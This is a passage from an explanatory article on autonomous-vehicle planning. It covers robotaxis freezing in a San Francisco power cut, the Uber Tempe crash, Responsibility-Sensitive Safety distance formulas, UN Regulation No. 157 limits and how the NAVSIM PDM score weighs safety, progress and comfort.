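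Human drivers who passed after an autonomous vehicle needed to brake harder than those who passed after another human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that these drivers slowed down late because they could not tell whether the autonomous vehicle was yielding or going. The shorter gaps could also mean that drivers expected the autonomous vehicle to be cautious and pressed closer to it. The average effect is small. The highest figure, 0.88 metres per second squared, is about a third of the added braking that would fail a car in FMVSS No. 127's false-alarm tests. A few drivers may still have needed to brake much harder than the average.

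### Robotaxis that stop and stay stopped

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Mijares Torres, Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that Waymo's cars froze in the middle of rides. Videos showed several cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

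Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of one power cut. The power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

A backlog like this can build up suddenly. Suppose a remote team can answer 60 requests an hour. If 50 arrive each hour, most cars wait only briefly. If 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits an hour for an answer. A check that causes little delay on an ordinary day can therefore stop much of a fleet when many cars meet the same problem at once.

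Smith points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the company treats each car as independent in both its driving software and its remote assistance.

One passenger told The Drive that he waited several minutes, phoned customer support, and got out and walked. He thought the car had been unable to handle so many people crossing without traffic lights. That sounds like the freezing robot problem, but he could not see what the planner calculated.

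City officials discussed the power cut at a public hearing in March 2026. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony from Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management. She said police had to help clear Waymo's cars from at least four junctions, and one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. Waymo said first responders had asked to be able to move its cars themselves, but it did not want this to become the default.

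Cars have also become stuck when there was no power cut. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a driver describes spending 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before she called the police. This single account does not establish how common such long stops are.

### When delay causes harm

The day before the San Francisco hearing, a stopped Waymo in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Futurism. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that on 14 September 2026 an empty Waymo blocked a fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway in the same city, and that a human supervisor had to intervene.

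TTC does not measure this kind of harm, because a stationary robotaxi is not closing on anything and the patient waiting for the ambulance may be several streets away. The planner would need a separate rule for emergency vehicles, or a penalty that depends on who is waiting when the car blocks the road.

Ordinary traffic delay also grows faster than the length of the stop. Suppose 10 cars a minute arrive in a lane that can release 30 a minute. A robotaxi that blocks the lane for 1 minute creates a queue of 10 cars, which takes another half minute to clear, for a total delay of 7.5 car-minutes. If it blocks the lane for 10 minutes, the queue reaches 100 cars and the total delay is 750 car-minutes. A stop 10 times as long therefore causes 100 times as much delay to others. A planner that counts only the robotaxi's own lost time would leave out almost all of this delay.

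In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. According to the letter, as reported by Carrier Management (2026), some vehicles blocked ambulances and firefighters, others drove into active emergency scenes, and some failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. A vehicle that does not recognise an emergency scene may stop where it should clear the way, or keep driving where it should stop, so making vehicles more or less cautious would not correct both mistakes.

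### Driving more decisively

After the power cut, Waymo said its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively".

A car that knows about a power cut has a good explanation for a dark traffic light, so it can be more confident that the four-way-stop rule applies. Knowing about the cut can reduce needless waiting without making the car more willing to cross when it is unsure what is happening, unlike telling the planner to accept more risk. That knowledge does not help the car detect a pedestrian or predict whether another driver will yield.

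Waymo's post gives the number of dark junctions its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck or how often remote staff rejected a car's plan. The rejection rate would show how much protection the checks provided. Removing many of the checks would reduce safety only slightly if staff almost always approved the plan, but would be dangerous if they often rejected it.

Markey (2026), a US senator, urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance because standards, and the qualifications of the people who answer cars' requests for help, vary widely between companies. This gives developers a reason to depend less on remote assistance, but a car that asks for help less often has to make more of the difficult decisions correctly by itself.

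The stop-sign recordings provide some support for more assertive driving. When the autonomous vehicle passed second, Lyft's vehicles needed to brake harder than Waymo's (0.65 against 0.39 metres per second squared). Rahmani and colleagues think that human drivers forced Lyft's vehicles to yield, and that Waymo's more human-like driving protected its vehicles from this. But Lyft recorded in one city and Waymo in six, so differences in junctions and local drivers could also have contributed.

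An assertive planner is dangerous if it assumes that everybody will give way. Trautman rejects that assumption because it would make his robot overaggressive. His joint forecast gives priority to neither the robot nor the people around it. If a person keeps walking towards the robot, the new observations outweigh the expectation that the person will make room, and the robot moves round the person. A car has to do the same, and it must recognise the refusal while it still has room to brake.

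Some road users should never have to make room for an autonomous vehicle. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports that a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get round police cars in November 2026. Passing slow vehicles is normally a reasonable way to make progress, but these police cars were deliberately holding back traffic. The incident does not establish whether Waymo's update played any part.

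### Delayed braking in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car's software waited too long to brake, and the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path.

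Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Its engineers had programmed a one-second delay because they were concerned that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the danger and the operator could take over, but the operator had been looking at a phone. With 0.2 seconds left, the software gave a warning and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had designed it not to use maximum braking when that could no longer prevent a collision.

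The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The one-second delay was therefore only part of what went wrong. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

The delay used up most of the distance in which braking could have helped. A car at a steady 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres in a second, and needs 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it starts braking that hard 1.2 seconds before it would otherwise reach a pedestrian, it hits them at about 10 miles per hour, compared with about 37 if it starts 0.2 seconds before. These figures assume that the brakes respond instantly, so the real difference would be somewhat smaller. A car should brake hard even when it can no longer avoid a crash, because a slower impact is much less likely to kill.

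Waymo's confirmation checks and Uber's delay both made a car wait before acting on uncertain information, but Waymo's cars waited at a standstill while Uber's kept driving towards the possible danger. Uber's car could have slowed down while its software checked. From 40 miles per hour, braking at only 2 metres per second squared when it first detected Herzberg would have stopped it in 80 metres, with about 100 available. But the software had not yet determined that she would enter the car's path, and a car that slowed this early for every object it could not classify would often brake unnecessarily.

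## Can safety be a limit to respect instead of a quantity to maximise?

If safety is a constraint, the planner discards every candidate action whose safety falls below a limit, then chooses among the rest for progress and comfort. Extra safety beyond the limit adds nothing to an action's score, so staying parked no longer ranks above driving. The result still depends on the limit, because one that is too loose allows crashes and one that is too strict makes the vehicle block the road.

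The best-known attempt to define such a limit is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it.

### Reasonable care instead of absolute safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. No action on a busy motorway is absolutely safe, because a car in the middle lane with others ahead, behind and on both sides cannot stop any of them from driving into it. The car can be sure of avoiding such positions only by staying parked.

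The more modest aim of RSS is that the vehicle should never cause an accident and should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. This comes from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone. RSS adds a definition of "reasonable" in metres and seconds, which the law lacks, by specifying the worst behaviour that a driver must expect from other road users.

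Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three aims for this definition:

- **Soundness:** it should agree with how people interpret the duty of care, and there should be no accidents if everyone follows it.
- **Usefulness:** it should not make the vehicle so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. A rule that a lane change must never affect anybody else would fail this test in most countries.
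- **Verifiability:** engineers should be able to prove that a vehicle complies.

Proof matters because test driving alone would take too long. The paper puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumes society will want autonomous vehicles to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The 170.7 million driverless miles Waymo had completed by December 2025 are less than 1 per cent of that distance.

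RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver has not given it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The safe following distance

For the first rule, RSS calculates the gap a follower needs in the worst case it must allow for. In that case, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard. The follower takes some time to react, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the vehicle ahead.

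Let v be the follower's speed and u the speed of the vehicle ahead. Let ρ be the follower's reaction time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, and b the braking it can guarantee afterwards. Let B be the assumed maximum braking of the vehicle ahead.

While reacting, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs another (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b to stop. The vehicle ahead covers u² ÷ 2B before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

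Safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough. Because B is larger than b, once the two speeds are equal the vehicle ahead slows down faster, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a at 2 and B at 8 metres per second squared. If the follower reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. The table also shows the two cases in between, and how many vehicles a lane could carry per hour if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

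| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Safe distance | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,760 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,720 |

All four rows rule out following 5 metres behind another car at the same speed, even though the TTC is infinite. But depending on its parameters, the same formula can more than halve a road's capacity. Choosing those parameters now sets the trade-off between safety and progress, which the planner's score did before.

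B is the hardest parameter to set because the braking ability of the car ahead is unknown. If B is set to 8 metres per second squared for the follower in the last row and the car ahead brakes at 9, the follower can run into it at about 6 metres per second. This happens only if the follower accelerates during its reaction time, since at constant speed it would stop just under a metre short. Raising B protects against this but increases the safe distance. In the extreme case, where every car ahead is treated as already stationary, the distance grows from 22 to 47 metres.

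Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, with different settings for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, covers part of this task by listing the minimum set of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how fast they may travel, how hard they may brake or accelerate, and how long they take to respond. It does not set the numbers, so two developers can both follow the standard and still keep very different distances.

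### What the vehicle must do when the gap is too short

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The proper response is for the follower to accelerate at no more than *a* during its reaction time, then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary, it must not set off. The vehicle ahead's only duty to the follower is not to brake harder than *B*.

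Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthways, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, with its own limits on acceleration. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind has to brake.

The sideways limits make it possible to drive next to other traffic. Suppose each car accelerates sideways at up to 1 metre per second squared for half a second, then corrects at the same rate. Each moves up to 0.25 metres, so the two need half a metre between them plus a small margin. In the case that Every and colleagues calculated, cars 1.8 metres wide would have 1.9 metres between them. A full swerve by one car would cause a crash within about a second, but the gap is ample under RSS because the ego vehicle may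 assume that its neighbour will not swerve like that.

The motorway example shows how a limit differs from a score. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20, and a faster car is 12 metres behind it in the next lane. Even with the half-second reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the faster car would need to be at least 56 metres behind, so RSS forbids the lane change as a reckless cut-in. RSS also requires a gap of 44 metres to the car ahead. If the ego vehicle caused the shortfall itself, it must brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder for about 0.6 seconds, although braking at 0.42 would be enough to avoid hitting the car ahead if that car kept its speed.

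In this example, choosing the action with the longest minimum time to collision (TTC) led to gentle braking, because another car was 20 metres behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not take that car into account, because it should have kept 35 metres back and has its own duty to brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend these limits for extreme cases, and want a separate driving policy that rarely brings the car near them. A good planner would have slowed the car well before the gap fell to 44 metres.

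### Avoiding a crash without causing another

The fifth rule applies when another road user has not responded properly and will crash if it carries on. Suppose a car in the lane to the right keeps drifting towards the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's basic duty is only to avoid moving towards that car, but under the fifth rule it must also brake or move left if either would prevent the crash.

The planner predicts the other car's motion by assuming it keeps its present acceleration, or brakes to a stop if it is already slowing. An evasive manoeuvre must avoid the other car if it moves as predicted, and must end at a safe distance from it. The manoeuvre must also respect the ego vehicle's duties to everyone else on the road. For example, the ego vehicle may not swerve into the path of a car close by on its left.

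Braking is different, because the ego vehicle's only duty to the driver behind is to brake no harder than B. RSS therefore permits any ordinary emergency stop, however close that driver is. If the driver hits the ego vehicle, they are responsible under RSS because they followed too closely. "Without causing another" crash means without breaking a duty to anyone else, so a second crash can still happen.

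RSS leaves out the driver behind partly to keep its rules consistent. On a single-lane road, every other road user sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and it can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. If RSS also required the ego vehicle to speed up when a car approached fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

### Pedestrians and hidden traffic

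For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different numbers. On a residential street where pedestrians have priority, the ego vehicle must allow for a standing pedestrian who starts to walk in any direction. A pedestrian who reacts in half a second, and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, covers 50 centimetres before stopping, so the vehicle must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around the pedestrian's starting point.

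Where vehicles have priority, the ego vehicle may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out while there is still room to stop, the vehicle must brake. If there is no longer room, the vehicle is not responsible for the crash under RSS.

Unlike collision probability, RSS does not account for how likely a pedestrian is to step out against a red light. If that chance is 20 per cent, a planner that minimises expected harm would slow down in advance, while RSS allows the vehicle to pass at normal speed. A planner that follows RSS can still slow down, but only if another part of its score favours doing so.

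RSS also lets the ego vehicle assume that hidden vehicles stay below a set speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority. Without this assumption, the ego vehicle would have to allow for a car at any speed behind every building, and could never pull out of a side road. It must still approach slowly enough to respond properly to anything moving below the set speed.

This may not solve the left turn that Shetty and colleagues studied, which was safe only if hidden cars were travelling at no more than 17 miles per hour. If the regulator's assumed speed were 25 miles per hour, the vehicle would still have to wait or edge forward until it could see. The vehicle could go if the assumed speed were 17, but most oncoming cars would be travelling faster than that.

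### Proofs and their assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower who responds properly never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than B. If the follower starts at a safe distance, the gap must become shorter than that distance before a crash can happen. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to work, so the follower either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument then applies from the new safe position. They extend the proof to several lanes, junctions and hidden vehicles, and conclude that no collisions would occur if all road users complied.

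Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the part about braking and following distance with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Their model does not prescribe a single acceleration. While the gap is safe, each car may choose any value within its limits, and the proof covers every possible choice. It relies on a condition that stays true throughout:

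Follower's position + v² ÷ 2b ≤ position of the vehicle ahead + u² ÷ 2B

In words, the follower's stopping point is never beyond that of the vehicle ahead. The researchers then narrowed the model down to specific controllers and translated these into Python in a way that preserves the proof. This let them test code derived from the proof instead of a separately written program that might not match it.

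A proof applies only while traffic moves as the model assumes. Strauss and Mitsch therefore derive monitors from the model to check whether the measured motion stays within what it allows. If the car ahead brakes at 9 metres per second squared and the model assumes at most 8, a monitor can report that the guarantee no longer holds, but it cannot restore the distance already lost.

The monitors also depend on accurate measurements. RSS covers driving decisions, and the 2017 paper deals with sensing errors separately, mainly by using independent sensing systems that can each detect the same object. The Cruise robotaxi had lost track of the woman beneath it, so an RSS check that applied only to tracked road users would have allowed it to pull over.

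### Filters that correct a planner's choice

A safety limit can run as a separate check on a planner that optimises something else. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, combine such a planner with RSS. The planner assumes that other drivers will cooperate and looks for the set of trajectories with the lowest total cost for all the vehicles involved. A simple RSS check runs 100 times a second and overrides the plan if a safety margin is too small, usually by braking fully until the margin is restored.

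In simulation, two vehicles approached a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, with no sign giving either priority. When both used an ordinary planner that predicted the other would hold its speed, both stopped and neither went through. With the cooperative planner, one went through first, then the other. When the other driver ignored the ego vehicle, the cooperative planner detected this early and gave way.

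The planner starts with a 50 per cent probability that the other driver will behave as the model predicts. Each planning step in which the driver does so halves the gap between that probability and 100 per cent. If giving way later would require braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, the planner goes ahead only when the probability is above 95 per cent. Reaching that level from 50 per cent takes four such steps in a row.

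In a second scene, Naumann and colleagues gave the planner a 99 per cent probability that an approaching car would turn off, but the car drove straight on. The ego vehicle still braked, though late. The separate limit lets the planner use a likely forecast without depending on it entirely. The study covers only two scenes and does not measure crash rates or traffic flow, so the effect of such filters on a busy road is still an open question.

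Full braking at the last moment is uncomfortable, and a filter can intervene more gradually. One common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter lets this quantity fall quickly while it is large and more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose the limit is a time headway of T seconds:

h = gap − T × v

If h may fall at a rate of at most k × h, the ego vehicle's acceleration must satisfy

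acceleration ≤ (u − v + k × h) ÷ T

Suppose T is 1.5 seconds, k is 0.5 per second, and the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a car travelling at 18. At a gap of 40 metres, the filter allows any acceleration up to 2 metres per second squared, so it would not change a planned acceleration of 1. At 32 metres it requires braking of at least 0.67, and at 30 metres, where h is zero, it requires at least 1.33.

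A filter like this can still require harder braking than the car can achieve. If the car ahead has slowed to 10 metres per second when h reaches zero, the formula requires braking at 6.7 metres per second squared, which may be impossible on a wet road. The RSS distance avoids this problem by including the braking of both cars from the start, but it requires a longer gap.

### Criticisms of RSS

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions and examined what follows from it. Their main objection is that RSS checks the ego vehicle against each road user separately, so it does not cover a crash between two others, even if the ego vehicle helped cause it. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind do the same, until a third driver runs into the second. In their logic, a driver who could refrain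 from contributing to such a crash but chooses not to has, in effect, contributed to it.

The 2017 paper partly answers this. If every driver in the chain kept a safe distance and responded properly, the repeated braking would not end in a crash. Checking road users one at a time also keeps the calculation fast and free of contradictions. But many drivers follow too closely, and a vehicle programmed to account for this can predict the crash. A planner that uses RSS can add a penalty for needless braking, but RSS alone permits phantom braking at up to B, which was 8 metres per second squared in the example.

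Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left the fourth and fifth rules out of their analysis because they found them too vague to formalise. That criticism fits the one-sentence versions of the rules better than the full model, which defines hidden traffic and legal evasive manoeuvres mathematically. Only the model's parameters remain vague, such as the assumed speed of a hidden car.

Their point about right of way is harder to answer. Everyone can obey a rule against taking right of way by waiting for ever, so they also require the group to give it to someone. Naumann and colleagues' two stopped vehicles had this problem, because both were perfectly safe and a safety limit did not require either to move.

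### The cut-in limit in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators have written limits of this kind into law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without the driver's involvement, at speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour. Much like the fifth RSS rule, it requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

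For a vehicle that cuts in at a lower speed, the regulation sets a limit on TTC that grows with the closing speed. The system must prevent a collision if

TTC > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the shortest TTC at which a car braking at 6 metres per second squared can still avoid the vehicle ahead, and the second adds 0.35 seconds of delay. The TTC is measured when that vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before then, and the vehicle must keep its forward speed.

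At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds.

| Closing speed | TTC limit | Gap at that TTC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The limit grows with the closing speed, which avoids one fault of a fixed threshold, but the formula has no term for grip. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 2.85 seconds at a closing speed of 20 metres per second. Unlike a limit inside a planner, this limit separates the collisions that the system must prevent from those that the regulation accepts as possibly unavoidable, and it doesn't tell the planner which action to choose.

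The rules on following distance are closer to a planner's constraint. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car must stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. RSS would require 17 metres with the quicker reaction and stronger braking used above, and 44 metres with the slower reaction and weaker braking. If another vehicle disrupts the gap, the regulation's response is gentler than that of RSS. The car must restore the gap without harsh braking, so that a small disturbance does not grow as it passes down a line of traffic. An emergency manoeuvre is justified only when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking below 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it.

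UNECE also protects the driver behind during a lane change. If traffic requires an approaching vehicle to slow down, the system may not force it to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared or let it come closer than the distance the ego vehicle covers in 1 second. In the motorway example that distance is 25 metres, so the regulation forbids moving over in front of a car only 12 metres behind.

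If no car is visible, the system must assume that one is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Where the speed limit is 130 km/h and the vehicle is travelling at 90 km/h, the sensors need to reach about 96 metres back. With a shorter range, the system cannot change lanes at that speed, even on an empty road. Longer-range sensors would let the vehicle make more progress without changing the safety limit.

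Newer UN rules cover fully driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts is a regulation with the number 185, as amendments published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show. The other is a global technical regulation. The proposal for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to:

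- run a safety management system
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- document a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task safely
- monitor and report on their vehicles after they go on sale

The January draft required a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is also a limit, but much broader than the cut-in formula. It can cover situations that no equation covers, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* and says they do not definitively validate the technology.

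### When every action breaks a limit

A planner that discards unsafe candidates may be left with none. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car, travelling at 15 metres per second, cuts in 10 metres ahead. With the half-second reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared, RSS requires a gap of 33 metres, so every candidate starts out violating the requirement.

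Under RSS, the car that cut in is at fault, and the ego vehicle should make an evasive manoeuvre that avoids a collision and restores a safe distance within a set planning time. The table shows four ways of braking, assuming that the brakes act immediately and the other car keeps a constant speed.

| Braking | Smallest gap | Time until the gap is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.7 m | 5.6 s |
| 3 m/s² | 5.8 m | 2.6 s |
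| 6 m/s² | 7.9 m | 1.2 s |
| 8 m/s² | 8.4 m | 0.9 s |

With a planning time of 3 seconds, the last three pass. The planner can then brake at 3 metres per second squared, which is easier on the passengers and any driver behind. The limit still works because it now requires the car to be at a safe distance again within 3 seconds, rather than never to be too close.

Another method turns the limit into a penalty that grows with the size of the breach, so the planner always has a best candidate. But this makes safety an objective again, with the same problems. For example, if the penalty counts only the missing distance to the car ahead, braking at 8 metres per second squared scores best, even if another car is close behind.

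Developers can also decide in advance which limits to relax. The UN regulation relaxes two for a car that has to stop because its driver hasn't taken over. When that car changes lanes, the system may plan for an approaching driver to brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared, compared with 3 in an ordinary lane change. The minimum distance also falls from 1 second to half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. Ranking all the rules by importance extends this idea to every limit.

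Sometimes no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. If the other car cuts in only 3 metres ahead and the ego vehicle is closing at 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle would have to brake at almost 17 metres per second squared to avoid it, far more than ordinary tyres allow. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if one exists, so it gives no way to choose the least bad of the remaining actions. The TTC of 0.3 seconds is also well below the UN limit of 1.18 seconds, but the regulation still forbids the system to switch itself off, and describes an emergency manoeuvre as one that avoids or mitigates a collision. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would reduce the impact speed from 10 to about 7 metres per second. To prefer that action, the planner needs a measure of harm that can rank actions even when all of them break the limit.

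## How are safety, progress and comfort combined in one decision?

The planner has to choose among the candidates that pass a safety limit, or occasionally among candidates that all fail it. In both cases it has to compare safety with progress and comfort. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the simulator later used to test PDM-Closed, suggested three ways to build its main score: a weighted sum of the measurements, a weighted sum of only the violations above a threshold, and a hierarchy. nuPlan's eventual score combines a weighted sum with gates, factors that cut the whole score when the vehicle violates a requirement. Other researchers rank the aims strictly, or keep every action that no other action beats on all aims.

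### Weighted sums and gates

A weighted sum gives each aim a score, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results:

Score = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort

The weights set how much of one measure the planner will trade for another. If safety and progress have equal weights, the planner will give up 0.1 of safety for anything more than 0.1 of progress. The method is fast and always produces a ranking, but it allows a large enough gain elsewhere to outweigh any loss of safety. At York's junction, the car moved towards the hidden motorbike because the weight on safety was too low.

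A weighted sum can also reject a reasonable compromise. Suppose one action scores 1 for safety and 0 for progress, another scores 0 for safety and 1 for progress, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the third action's weighted score is always 0.45, while at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

A gate multiplies the sum by 1 if the action meets a requirement and by 0 if it does not, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision. But a gate gives the same 0 to a scrape at walking pace and a fatal crash, so it does not distinguish between them. It also gives the same 1 to missing a pedestrian by 10 centimetres and missing them by 2 metres. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that high-scoring trajectories often lie close to the limit of what the gates allow.

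### The terms of the PDM score

The Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score uses both methods. Its best-known use is in NAVSIM, a test in which a planner receives real sensor recordings and returns a trajectory for the next 4 seconds. NAVSIM simulates that trajectory without letting the planner revise it, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score as

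PDM score = no at-fault collision × drivable area × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 after hitting a static object; otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area | 0 if the vehicle leaves the road; otherwise 1 |
| TTC | 0 if the time-to-collision falls below a threshold at any step; otherwise 1 |
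| Progress | Distance along the route, as a share of a safe maximum |
| Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

The score excludes collisions that happen while the ego vehicle is stationary or in which another driver hits it from behind. The developers acknowledge that the scene behind the vehicle therefore has little effect on the score. If the vehicle makes an unnecessary emergency stop and a tailgating driver hits it, it can lose points for progress and comfort but not for the crash.

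For the TTC term, the evaluator projects the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading from every step of the trajectory. The PDM score is a reimplementation of nuPlan's score, where the threshold is 0.95 seconds, according to *Driving is a Game* and *ASSCG* (2026). All values above the threshold count the same, but a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a TTC of more than 0.95 seconds to avoid a collision when the closing speed is above 11.4 metres per second. The score also has no term for headway, so it does not penalise tailgating at a steady speed.

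The evaluator measures a candidate's progress against a second planner, PDM-Closed, which searches its own proposals for the greatest distance it can cover without a collision or leaving the road. The progress score is the candidate's distance divided by that maximum. If PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres and the candidate covers 36, the score is 0.9. When the maximum is below 5 metres, the evaluator disregards low progress, presumably to avoid penalising a car for waiting in a queue.

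With this normalisation, the value of an extra metre depends on the maximum distance. An extra metre adds about 1 point out of 100 to the score when the maximum is 40 metres, and about 4 points when it is 10 metres. Small gains in distance therefore raise the score most in slow traffic, where pedestrians are often close by.

### Three candidates and a tie

Suppose three candidates avoid a collision and stay on the road, so that both gates equal 1.

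| Candidate | TTC | Progress | Comfort | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.958 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.583 |
| Push through a tight gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 |

Keeping speed scores much better than the other two options, so the tie between them has no effect while keeping speed is possible. If roadworks close the lane ahead, the planner must choose between the tied options, and a rounding error could determine which one it picks.

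The tie is not acceptable in that case, because stopping delays the passengers, whereas pushing through brings the car within a second of a collision based on a forecast that may be wrong. Stopping could be more dangerous in a fast motorway lane, but the score would not reflect this either, because it leaves out crashes from behind.

The tie occurs because TTC and progress have the same weight. If two candidates are equally comfortable, one that fails the TTC term can at best tie with one that passes it, and only by making full progress while the other makes none. This protection is lost if the car can stop only by braking hard enough to fail the comfort term. Stopping then scores 5 ÷ 12, or 0.417, and the planner pushes through the gap. A candidate that brakes this hard wins only if its progress is above 0.4.

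Developers could prevent this by giving TTC a weight above 7, the combined weight of progress and comfort. With a weight of 8, the hard stop scores 0.533 and pushing through scores 0.467. No candidate that fails the TTC term can then outscore one that passes it, so TTC takes strict priority over progress and comfort.

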